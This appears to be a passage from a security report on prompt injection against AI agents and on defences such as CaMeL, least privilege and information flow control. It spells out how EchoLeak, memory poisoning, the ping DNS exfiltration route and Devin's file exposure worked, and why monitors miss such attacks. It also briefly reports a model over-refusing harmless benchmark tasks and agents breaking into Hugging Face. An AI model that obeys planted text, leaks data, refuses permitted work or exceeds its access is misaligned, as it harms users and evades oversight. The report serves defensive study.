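One proposed remedy is for each skill to declare which files, commands and network addresses it needs. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can write a false description to match the declaration. But if the agent's software enforces the declaration, a skill for formatting spreadsheets that declares no network access can't send the spreadsheets anywhere. Enforcement helps less when the legitimate task needs the same access as the attack, as with a backup skill.

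Permissions also protect an agent only if an attacker can't set them. Qu and colleagues found that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a person present. A settings file in the project could then approve commands in advance, so an attacker needed to add only two files. They also found that Codex's sandbox, which limits where the agent can write, did not stop the agent from creating poisoned package settings inside the permitted folder. Vendors confirmed four vulnerabilities from the study and fixed two.

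The OpenHands team added a warning to the agent's system prompt that project text is untrusted. The agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three cases are too few to show how reliable the warning is, or whether the agent still follows legitimate project rules.

Reviewers can judge a skill's purpose as well as its access, but they can't keep up with everything published. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions to major marketplaces rose from under 50 to more than 500 within weeks. Reviewers can instead check only the skills that a scanner flags, as the *MalSkills* researchers did when they found that 400 of 620 flagged skills were malicious. Liu and colleagues suggest having a separate language model compare a skill's instructions with its declaration and explain them to the user, though the attacker's text may manipulate that model too. Qu and colleagues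 propose using several different models, because only 1.6% of their skills got past all three models in Claude Code. However, they had not tuned the skills to defeat all three at once, as an attacker could.

Reviewing each skill separately can also miss an attack in which a harmless-looking skill tells the agent to download a second, openly malicious one. A marketplace could require skills to include everything they need, but that would exclude any skill that relies on current information from a website.

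Publisher signatures would make it easier to remove everything from one source, which matters when two accounts can publish hundreds of malicious skills. But *Technical Report* notes that attackers republish the same skills under new names, so signing deters them more if publishers have to prove who they are and can't easily open another account after a ban.

Qu and colleagues also recommend setting permissions for each skill. This is difficult when several skills share a context window, because the software can't trace an action to the skill that caused it. The software could instead run each skill in its own agent, with a separate context window and only the credentials the task needs. That agent would return just its result to the main agent. A malicious presentation skill could then leak the presentation but not the user's email. Isolation would do little against money-radar, which needs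 only its publisher's website to give biased advice.

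## What happens when a deployed agent reads hostile text?

If an assistant reads email from strangers, an attacker can target it without getting the user to install anything. In 2025, researchers showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They reported the problem to Microsoft, which fixed it before they published. The assistant acted on the meaning of the email's text, and ordinary software flaws then let the data out. In related demonstrations, researchers planted instructions in an assistant's memory and sent secrets out through a command that needed no approval. By 2026, criminals were also writing hostile text for agents, although the main reports describe attempts rather than confirmed losses.

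### EchoLeak from arrival to loss

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and Teams chats they can access. Outsiders can't query it, so they have to attack it through something it reads. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found a way to do this and called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

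The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information in its context window into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

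| Step | Input | Permission used | Why existing controls allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | the attacker's email | outsiders can email employees | Microsoft's injection classifier missed instructions addressed to a person |
| Retrieval | the employee's question | Copilot can search the employee's mailbox | Copilot put outside emails and internal documents in the same context window |
| Collection | instructions in the email | Copilot can read what the employee can read | the employee was entitled to the data |
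| Answer | an image address containing the data | Copilot can include links and images in answers | the filter for external links missed some ways of writing them |
| Departure | the browser's request for the image | the browser can load images from approved domains | an approved Microsoft service would fetch any address passed to it |

The email never mentioned Copilot or AI. The researchers phrased it as a request to the employee, and an honest colleague could send a similar one, so this part of the attack is semantic. They also included an instruction never to refer to the email, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source.

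The access check at the collection step worked as intended, because Copilot was reading the documents for an employee who was allowed to see them. But the instruction to collect secrets came from someone who wasn't allowed to see them, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation".

The last two steps relied on more ordinary flaws. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple markup language, and its filter removed external links written in the most common way. Markdown also lets a writer put a label in the text and the address elsewhere, and the filter missed links and images in that format. The browser would still have blocked an image from the attacker's server, because its policy allowed images only from approved domains. However, those domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages on request, so the browser contacted that service,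 which then contacted the attacker's server.

Ravia describes the bypass of the browser policy as a "traditional" vulnerability. Both flaws are syntactic by this report's definitions, because software can recognise every Markdown link format, or an address nested inside another, without interpreting the answer. Fixing them would have blocked this route but would not have stopped Copilot from following the instructions in the email. An attacker who found another way to send data out could have reused the same text. Willison considers EchoLeak an extended version of a leak already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

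Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, but that wording is misleading because the only known use was by the researchers who reported it.

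### Hostile text in stored memories

EchoLeak's instructions affected Copilot only when it retrieved the email. A 2024 attack lasted longer by exploiting ChatGPT's Memories feature, which saves information about a user for later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses it as one of 11 attacks on agents.

A user had the ChatGPT app for Mac process a hostile document or website. Text in it caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image with the data in its address. The attack used the app's permissions to save memories and contact any server. No control kept a stranger's text out of the memory store, which was meant for the user's own preferences.

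Saving the text also obscured where it came from. When ChatGPT first read the web page, a defence could in principle have marked the text as untrusted. Once the text was in memory, it looked like something the user wanted ChatGPT to remember. Closing the page or deleting the document would not have removed it from memory.

### Poisoned retrieval stores and memories

An attacker can also poison the documents a system searches before it answers. Many retrieval systems split documents into chunks and represent each chunk as a vector. They do the same with the question and retrieve the chunks with the highest similarity scores:

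similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. A poisoned chunk has no effect unless it scores high enough for the system to retrieve it, so the attacker has to anticipate the question or cover many possible ones. The EchoLeak email tried to cover many by repeating its instructions under headings about different workplace topics. If Copilot split the email into chunks, each could match a different question. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

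An attacker could also change random characters in copies of the text to spread their vectors across the range of possible questions, though this was not necessary for EchoLeak. A language model can usually still read an altered copy, but the copy's vector may be quite different from the original's. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between texts about greeting cards and the philosophy of science.

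*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of poisoned memory: malicious rules, false facts, forged authorisations and instructions that wait for a trigger. A forged authorisation might state that the user has already approved payments to a certain company. It contains no command, but an agent could believe it and skip a confirmation it would otherwise request.

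Ruan and colleagues tested a defence called HARD against poisoned memories and other attacks. HARD uses language models to study runs in which the defence failed, identify the responsible part and rewrite it. On separate test tasks with HARD, poisoned memories succeeded 6.7% of the time and indirect prompt injection 1.0%. The agent completed 86% of users' tasks despite poisoned memories, up from 56%. Across all four types of attack in the study, attacks succeeded 13% to 66% of the time against handwritten defences.

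Each test began with the poison already in the agent's memory, so the 6.7% success rate doesn't account for the difficulty of planting it. The researchers also used adaptive attacks only for direct injection, so an attacker who tuned the memories against HARD might do better. One planted memory can also affect many tasks. A 6.7% chance on each of 20 independent tasks would give about a 75% chance of at least one success. The real figure would probably be lower, because many tasks would have nothing to do with the poisoned memory.

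### Data leaving through a permitted command

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A code file contained a hidden instruction to read secrets such as API keys, the passwords programs use to access online services. Claude Code had permission to read the file that held these secrets, but it asked for the developer's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains.

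The developers of Claude Code had exempted `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. To contact a computer by name, `ping` first looks up the computer's numerical address. The lookup for a name in the attacker's domain goes to a server the attacker controls. The planted instruction made Claude Code include the secret in such a name, so the lookup delivered the secret to the attacker.

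The approved Teams service in EchoLeak had a similar weakness. In both cases, someone approved a tool or domain by name without considering everything it could do with the text passed to it. Engineers can correct such mistakes one at a time, but agents often have access to a full command line with hundreds of programs.

### Why monitoring is hard

These attacks are hard to detect in the agent's logs because the agent uses its own account, calls tools it has permission to use and formats each request correctly. The fault is that the agent's actions don't follow from what the user wanted, and a log of tool calls doesn't record how the two are connected.

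*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Devin, another coding agent. Text on a website made Devin start a web server that exposed its files, then make the server public with a tool intended for testing. The attacker received the address. A developer who wanted to show a client an unfinished website could ask for much the same steps, so whether they are appropriate depends on who asked and which files the developer meant to share.

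The paper attributes part of the problem to a "semantic gap". A company may have a rule against sharing sensitive data, but the software that enforces rules works with file names, commands and network addresses. For example, an operating system can control which folders a browser may write to, but not which website should receive a particular cookie, so the browser must decide that. Agents lack comparable layers between a broad request in plain language and the commands that carry it out.

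The user's request can guide what the agent should do, but people rarely spell out every step. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program expects it to read documentation and try things they didn't mention. A monitor that flagged every step missing from the request would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, while one that allowed any plausible step would also allow a well-written attack.

*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) advises security teams to look for unexpected file access or outgoing connections, particularly after an agent reads outside content. That narrows the search, but an email assistant will often open a file because of a legitimate message. As with the classifiers discussed earlier, even a small false-alarm rate can make the few real attacks hard to find.

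The record of an attack may also be outside the company's systems. In 2025, researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail account and browse the web. Hidden text in an email made Deep Research find private data and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's device logs. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

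### Secrets that no longer match a pattern

Many companies use data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages and files for confidential information. It may look for keywords or for a known format, such as a 16-digit card number. It can also compare outgoing text with stored fingerprints of confidential documents, often made from short sequences of words.

Suppose a confidential plan contains the sentence "We will close the Denver plant in March." Software that fingerprints every sequence of five words would store four fingerprints for this sentence. All four match if an agent copies the sentence into an email, but none match if it writes "The Colorado factory shuts down this spring", which reveals nearly the same secret. A French translation would not match either. The company could add "Denver" to a keyword list, but that would flag every harmless message that mentions Denver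 and still miss the paraphrase.

A password or card number can't be paraphrased, but an agent can encode it, spell out the digits or split it between two messages. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which text in a phishing email made Copilot search the user's mailbox and encode what it found as invisible characters in a link. The user had to click the link to send the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

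Decoding outgoing text has the same limit as decoding incoming text, because an attacker can describe a private code to the agent. An outgoing request need not even contain the secret. Suppose the attacker's website has 1,024 ordinary-looking pages and the agent chooses which one to visit based on the secret. Each visit can reveal

log₂(1,024) = 10 bits

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so two visits are enough to reveal it. Neither of the visited addresses has to include any of the PIN's digits.

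Pattern matching is still useful against accidental leaks and attackers who don't disguise the data. But language models have made disguising it easier. An attacker once had to write code for each encoding, but can now use planted text to ask an agent to summarise a document in another language. A second model might recognise a paraphrase if it were told which facts were confidential, but it would have to distinguish a leak from an employee's legitimate use of the same facts.

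### Attacks outside the laboratory in 2026

Researchers designed all of the attacks above. Evidence of attacks by criminals is harder to interpret, because finding hostile text on a website doesn't show that an agent read it, and an agent that did read it might not follow its instructions.

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns. Many early matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The remaining text included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious instructions.

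The malicious category of prompt injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The percentage alone doesn't show how many pages were involved. One example tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought it was unlikely to succeed. Most of the text seemed to come from individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks, without the advanced methods in recent research.

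The study probably missed some of the most serious text. A search for known patterns may not find instructions phrased like a normal business request, as in EchoLeak. The study also did not cover social media, which it left for later work, and a web archive does not contain private emails.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the trade press covered in July 2026, gives clearer evidence of attempts to harm users. In one of the two campaigns it describes, an attacker created fake documentation for a Python library and made it rank highly in search results. Using text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The page also offered payment in cryptocurrency, after which it displayed a fake key. Zscaler found that the same attacker ran ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

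The page made the same demand of human developers, so it combined both kinds of semantic attack. An agent might pay because it believed the false claim about the licence or because it obeyed the hidden instructions.

Zscaler tested 26 language models in an agent with browsing and payment tools. Four of them, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini, made the payment. The company describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", but it ran the test in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. The results also don't show how often any of the four would pay.

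The second campaign used a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when other web sources were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

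Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums have also started developing and advertising tools for such attacks. Underhill says that some services started at about $150 a month and generated malicious emails and PDF files, while other tools targeted calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF designed to make an agent find and send spreadsheets. The advertisements suggest that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the tools work. Several techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

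Neither Zscaler nor Proofpoint reported a confirmed loss caused by an agent. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to the campaigns Zscaler described, but Zscaler's report doesn't document any. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but no payment matched the small sum requested on the website, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Zscaler suspects the attacker used the wallet in earlier scams.

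The wallet also doesn't show every payment, because the site accepted cards, and card payments leave no public record. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A victim might not notice a $3 charge, and someone whose data was stolen through an image request would have even less reason to suspect it.

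## Which runtime controls work without judging meaning?

A runtime control can check an action before an agent takes it, without interpreting the text that prompted it. If the software around an assistant blocks all email to addresses outside the company, a stranger's message can't make the assistant email documents to one, however it is worded. Controls like this offer guarantees that filters and training don't, and they have stopped nearly all the attacks in published tests. But they also block some work that people want an agent to do, and someone still has to decide what the rules should allow.

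### The model as an untrusted component

An operating system blocks a program from opening files it has no permission to open, without assessing whether the program is well behaved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model in an agent the same way and assume nothing about how it will behave, because attackers have repeatedly got past defences that rely on the model. The controls belong where the agent acts, for example where it opens a file, runs a command or saves a memory. Controls placed there apply whatever the cause of a bad action, even when no outside attacker is directing the agent, as in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

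The paper applies several long-established security principles to agents. One is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises the morning's email needs to read the inbox but not send anything, so the software can switch off the sending tool. A planted instruction to forward emails then has no effect, even if the model tries to follow it.

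A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. For a payment agent, the policy might allow payments of up to $50 to existing payees. The monitor checks the amount and account number against the policy and doesn't need to read the invoice that led to the request.

Complete mediation means no request can avoid the monitor. If the monitor checks the email tool but the agent also has an unrestricted command line, the agent can send mail with a command. The monitor has to cover every route to the same effect, including indirect routes through other services.

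Permissions alone can't deal with an agent that needs both to read the payroll and to email people outside the company. Information flow control adds labels to data by source or secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. The policy can then let the agent do both things but block any outside email containing payroll data. A value computed from several inputs gets all their labels:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

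*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies its 11 attacks by the principles they violated, and all 11 involved a forbidden flow of information. The researchers classified the attacks after the fact and did not build the missing controls and repeat the attacks.

### Dropping to the privileges of the source

David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger can email someone but can't search the recipient's mailbox, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Otherwise, David C warns, an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools.

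If the context window contains text from several parties, the model should keep only the permissions that all of them have. An assistant that reads mail from 20 strangers would then have almost no permissions. It could still be useful if one component read the hostile text and a separate one took actions.

### What six design patterns forbid

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to divide an agent's work. Each must prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once the agent has read it.

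| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't add or replace actions in the plan | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | The model that reads a document can't use tools or affect how other documents are read | Produce a wrong answer about its own document |
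| Dual LLM | The model that uses tools can't see untrusted text, and the model that sees it can't use tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text can't change a program written in advance | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt can't influence the final answer, because the system has removed it by then | Affect the first step, such as a database query |

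If the recruiter's system uses the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each CV and may return only a number from 1 to 10. Ordinary software rejects any other output and sorts the candidates by score. Hidden text in a CV can raise that candidate's score, but it can't lower a rival's or make the system send an email.

All six patterns prevent agents from doing some tasks. An action selector can direct a customer to the password page but can't investigate an unusual complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise building agents for narrower jobs.

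### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL combines two of these patterns, Dual LLM and code-then-execute, with information flow control. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

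A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. Before anything opens the email, it writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to = address, text = "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line fetches the email, but the privileged model never sees it. The second line passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.

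The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. The email came from outside, so it is untrusted. The address is also untrusted, because the quarantined model took it from the email. The text of the reminder came from the user's request, so it is trusted.

The interpreter checks the policy before each tool call. In this example, the program may always fetch the last email but may send a message only to a trusted recipient. The system sends the reminder if the user has already approved the address, and can ask the user if the address is unknown.

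If the latest email is from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction fails because the quarantined model has no tool for forwarding mail and the program contains no such step. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, but the interpreter then finds an unknown recipient and stops to ask, without having to judge whether the email is deceptive.

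CaMeL adds this last check to the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern alone would have sent the message to the attacker. That matters little for a reminder, but CaMeL's developers give the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in meeting notes and send him a document. Without the check, anyone who could alter the notes could have the document sent to themselves.

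The guarantee depends on tracking the labels correctly, which is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if their secret bank balance is low. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes that variable. If the balance is high, the change never happens and the mark stays labelled public, although it reveals something about the balance. A later step can then send an email only to customers marked as rich, and the attacker learns whether the balance is high by seeing if the email arrives.

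### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file. It also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same environment:

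(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. The researchers avoided a language model judge because the planted text might fool it too. They report three measures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

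The measures have to be read together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero. The benchmark's standard attacks are fixed texts, although its designers intended others to add adaptive ones.

### CaMeL's results and their cost

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents. Later tests confirmed its security but found a much larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. The SecureClaw system, which lets the model choose each step as results come in, completed 59 and had a low attack success rate.

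Part of CaMeL's low attack rate can come from agents that stop early. For example, an agent that shows the user a bill instead of paying it is safe from a planted payment instruction, but it hasn't completed the task. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls before stopping, often after displaying what it had retrieved.

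Differences in setup probably explain some of the difference between the studies' results. The privileged model has to write its program before seeing any results, so it needs to know what format each tool returns. CaMeL's developers added this information to the tool descriptions, while *MetaPermit* tested the system as supplied.

Garby and colleagues measured the policies' downside more directly by testing with and without them. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. The table also includes Randori, which they built as a successor to CaMeL. The totals differ because some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish.

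| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 31 of 48 |

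Writing the program in advance gave nearly all the protection. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that no sensible program for the user's task would contain. Enabling the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

The policies may matter more than this suggests. An attacker who knew the agent ran CaMeL would try to corrupt a value inside the program, which only the policies can prevent, rather than attempt actions the program doesn't include.

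Randori is written in a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A machine-checked proof shows that the interpreter tracks these labels correctly. The agent tests and revises its program on made-up data until it works, so errors caused by real, possibly hostile data never influence its revisions. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage may come from looser rules. The comparison also covers only 16 different tasks, so small differences mean little.

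### Several agents, or a screen

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave separate CaMeL protection to three agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

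The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model interpreted the instruction as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

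The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends a fixed instruction and passes the summary in a separate field that the other agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

The researchers measured the effect on task completion using AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for cooperating agents, with no data-flow policies in force. Protecting each agent separately reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, separate protection reduced it by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85.

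Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs with many branches. A second model answers questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the answers determine which branch the program takes. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

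The system kept 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance when the researchers counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% when they allowed only one attempt. Someone using the system for real work might not know which of the five attempts had succeeded, and might not want the agent to perform the same action five times.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker can still insert false information when an assistant's plan is fixed. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan is to read the calendar and email John. A hostile calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change the entire text of the email, so that John receives false information from someone he trusts.

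*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output of this kind as one of three gaps in CaMeL. The other two are its trust in the user's initial prompt, which may include text copied from a hostile website, and side channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from indirect evidence such as how long a program takes to run.

Both successful attacks on Randori changed a permitted argument. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The agent did so, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks "semantic in nature" and beyond what information flow control can address. CaMeL's developers excluded the same case from the threats they claimed to stop. A genuine file and a hostile one have the same source and call for the same action, so telling them apart requires knowing what the user owes.

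Attackers can also exploit what an agent sees on a screen. Foerster and colleagues describe branch steering, in which the attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The agent's plan already includes a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. Policies are difficult to apply because a click at a particular position might close a banner or confirm a purchase. The researchers tried checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but neither reliably stopped the attack without interfering with ordinary tasks.

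### Writing a policy from a vague request

A monitor can enforce a rule only if someone has stated it precisely. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the team. The policy has to specify who is on the team, whether contractors count, and whether the version with salaries may be sent. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's task is unknown until the user types it and may change as the work proceeds.

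*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as an open research problem. It calls for a way to translate natural language into a formal policy and verify that both permit the same actions. It also acknowledges that no program can check this match directly, because the original request may be ambiguous.

A developer could use another language model to write the policy or approve each action. That model would interpret the request better than a fixed rule can, but it would be as unpredictable as the agent. If it also read text from outside sources, an attacker could try to manipulate both the model and the agent.

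### Labels that spread

Labels accumulate as an agent works. Suppose an assistant reads a payroll file, a stranger's email and a web page, then drafts a message. A language model mixes everything in its context window, so it is safest to assume the draft contains something from all three. The draft is therefore labelled both secret and untrusted, and under a strict policy the assistant can't send it to anyone, even if it contains only a meeting time.

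CaMeL delays the problem by keeping values in separate variables, so an address from an email doesn't affect the label of a date the user typed. But when the quarantined model summarises several documents, the summary gets all their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each source influenced an output instead of assuming that all of them did, but treats how to do this as unsolved. A policy based on such estimates could also no longer rule out a leak completely.

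The usual solution is to allow exceptions. Declassification lets a program release particular secret information, and endorsement lets it treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Some tasks are impossible without these exceptions. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement from Randori, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Removing it also blocked the attack that replaced the payment file.

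Each exception requires a judgement about meaning. To endorse the file, Randori's planning model has to decide that the user wants to make whatever payment the file specifies. CaMeL's policies require similar decisions about which recipients a user would trust. These judgements are easier than detecting a hostile email because a person or model makes them from the user's words before any hostile text arrives, and each concerns one recipient or file instead of everything a stranger might write.

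### Approval prompts

When a policy can't settle a question, the software can ask the user. This works if the user knows something the software doesn't, such as Bob's real address. It is less useful when the prompt shows a long command that the user can't interpret.

People who see frequent prompts also learn to approve them without reading. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack, the user will see a malicious request about once every 200 days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among their system's limitations. Neither group gives a measurement of how often people make this mistake with agents.

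It might help if approval prompts showed, for example, that an address came from a stranger's email and doesn't match the one in the user's contacts. CaMeL already tracks where values come from, so its prompts could include this. Asking users less often would also help, but the policy would then have to allow or refuse more actions automatically.

### The case for relying on robust models

The opposing view is that developers should concentrate on making models resist attacks, because strict designs make agents much less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises and answers this objection, while accepting that model-level defences can prevent many attacks and that controls outside the model take engineering work and make agents slower and less useful.

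Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo provide some support for this view. The table shows attack success rates over 949 test cases for each model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL for each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
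| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful and did not prevent any attacks that the test could detect. The low attack success rates reported for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that it would prevent few attacks on those models too.

AgentDojo may also understate how much strict designs limit an agent. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes longer tasks in which the agent has to adapt its plan and use helpful instructions from third parties. A planner that must write its whole program before reading anything can't add a step it learns about only from a manual.

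A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Fable 5 frequently refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, and similar caution may have lowered its attack success rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general robustness, because the test used only the benchmark's attacks. They cite a large study in which adaptive attackers succeeded at least some of the time against every leading model tested.

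Even on these attacks, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that encountered 1,000 planted instructions would carry out about four. This might be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to review, but not for one that can transfer a company's money.

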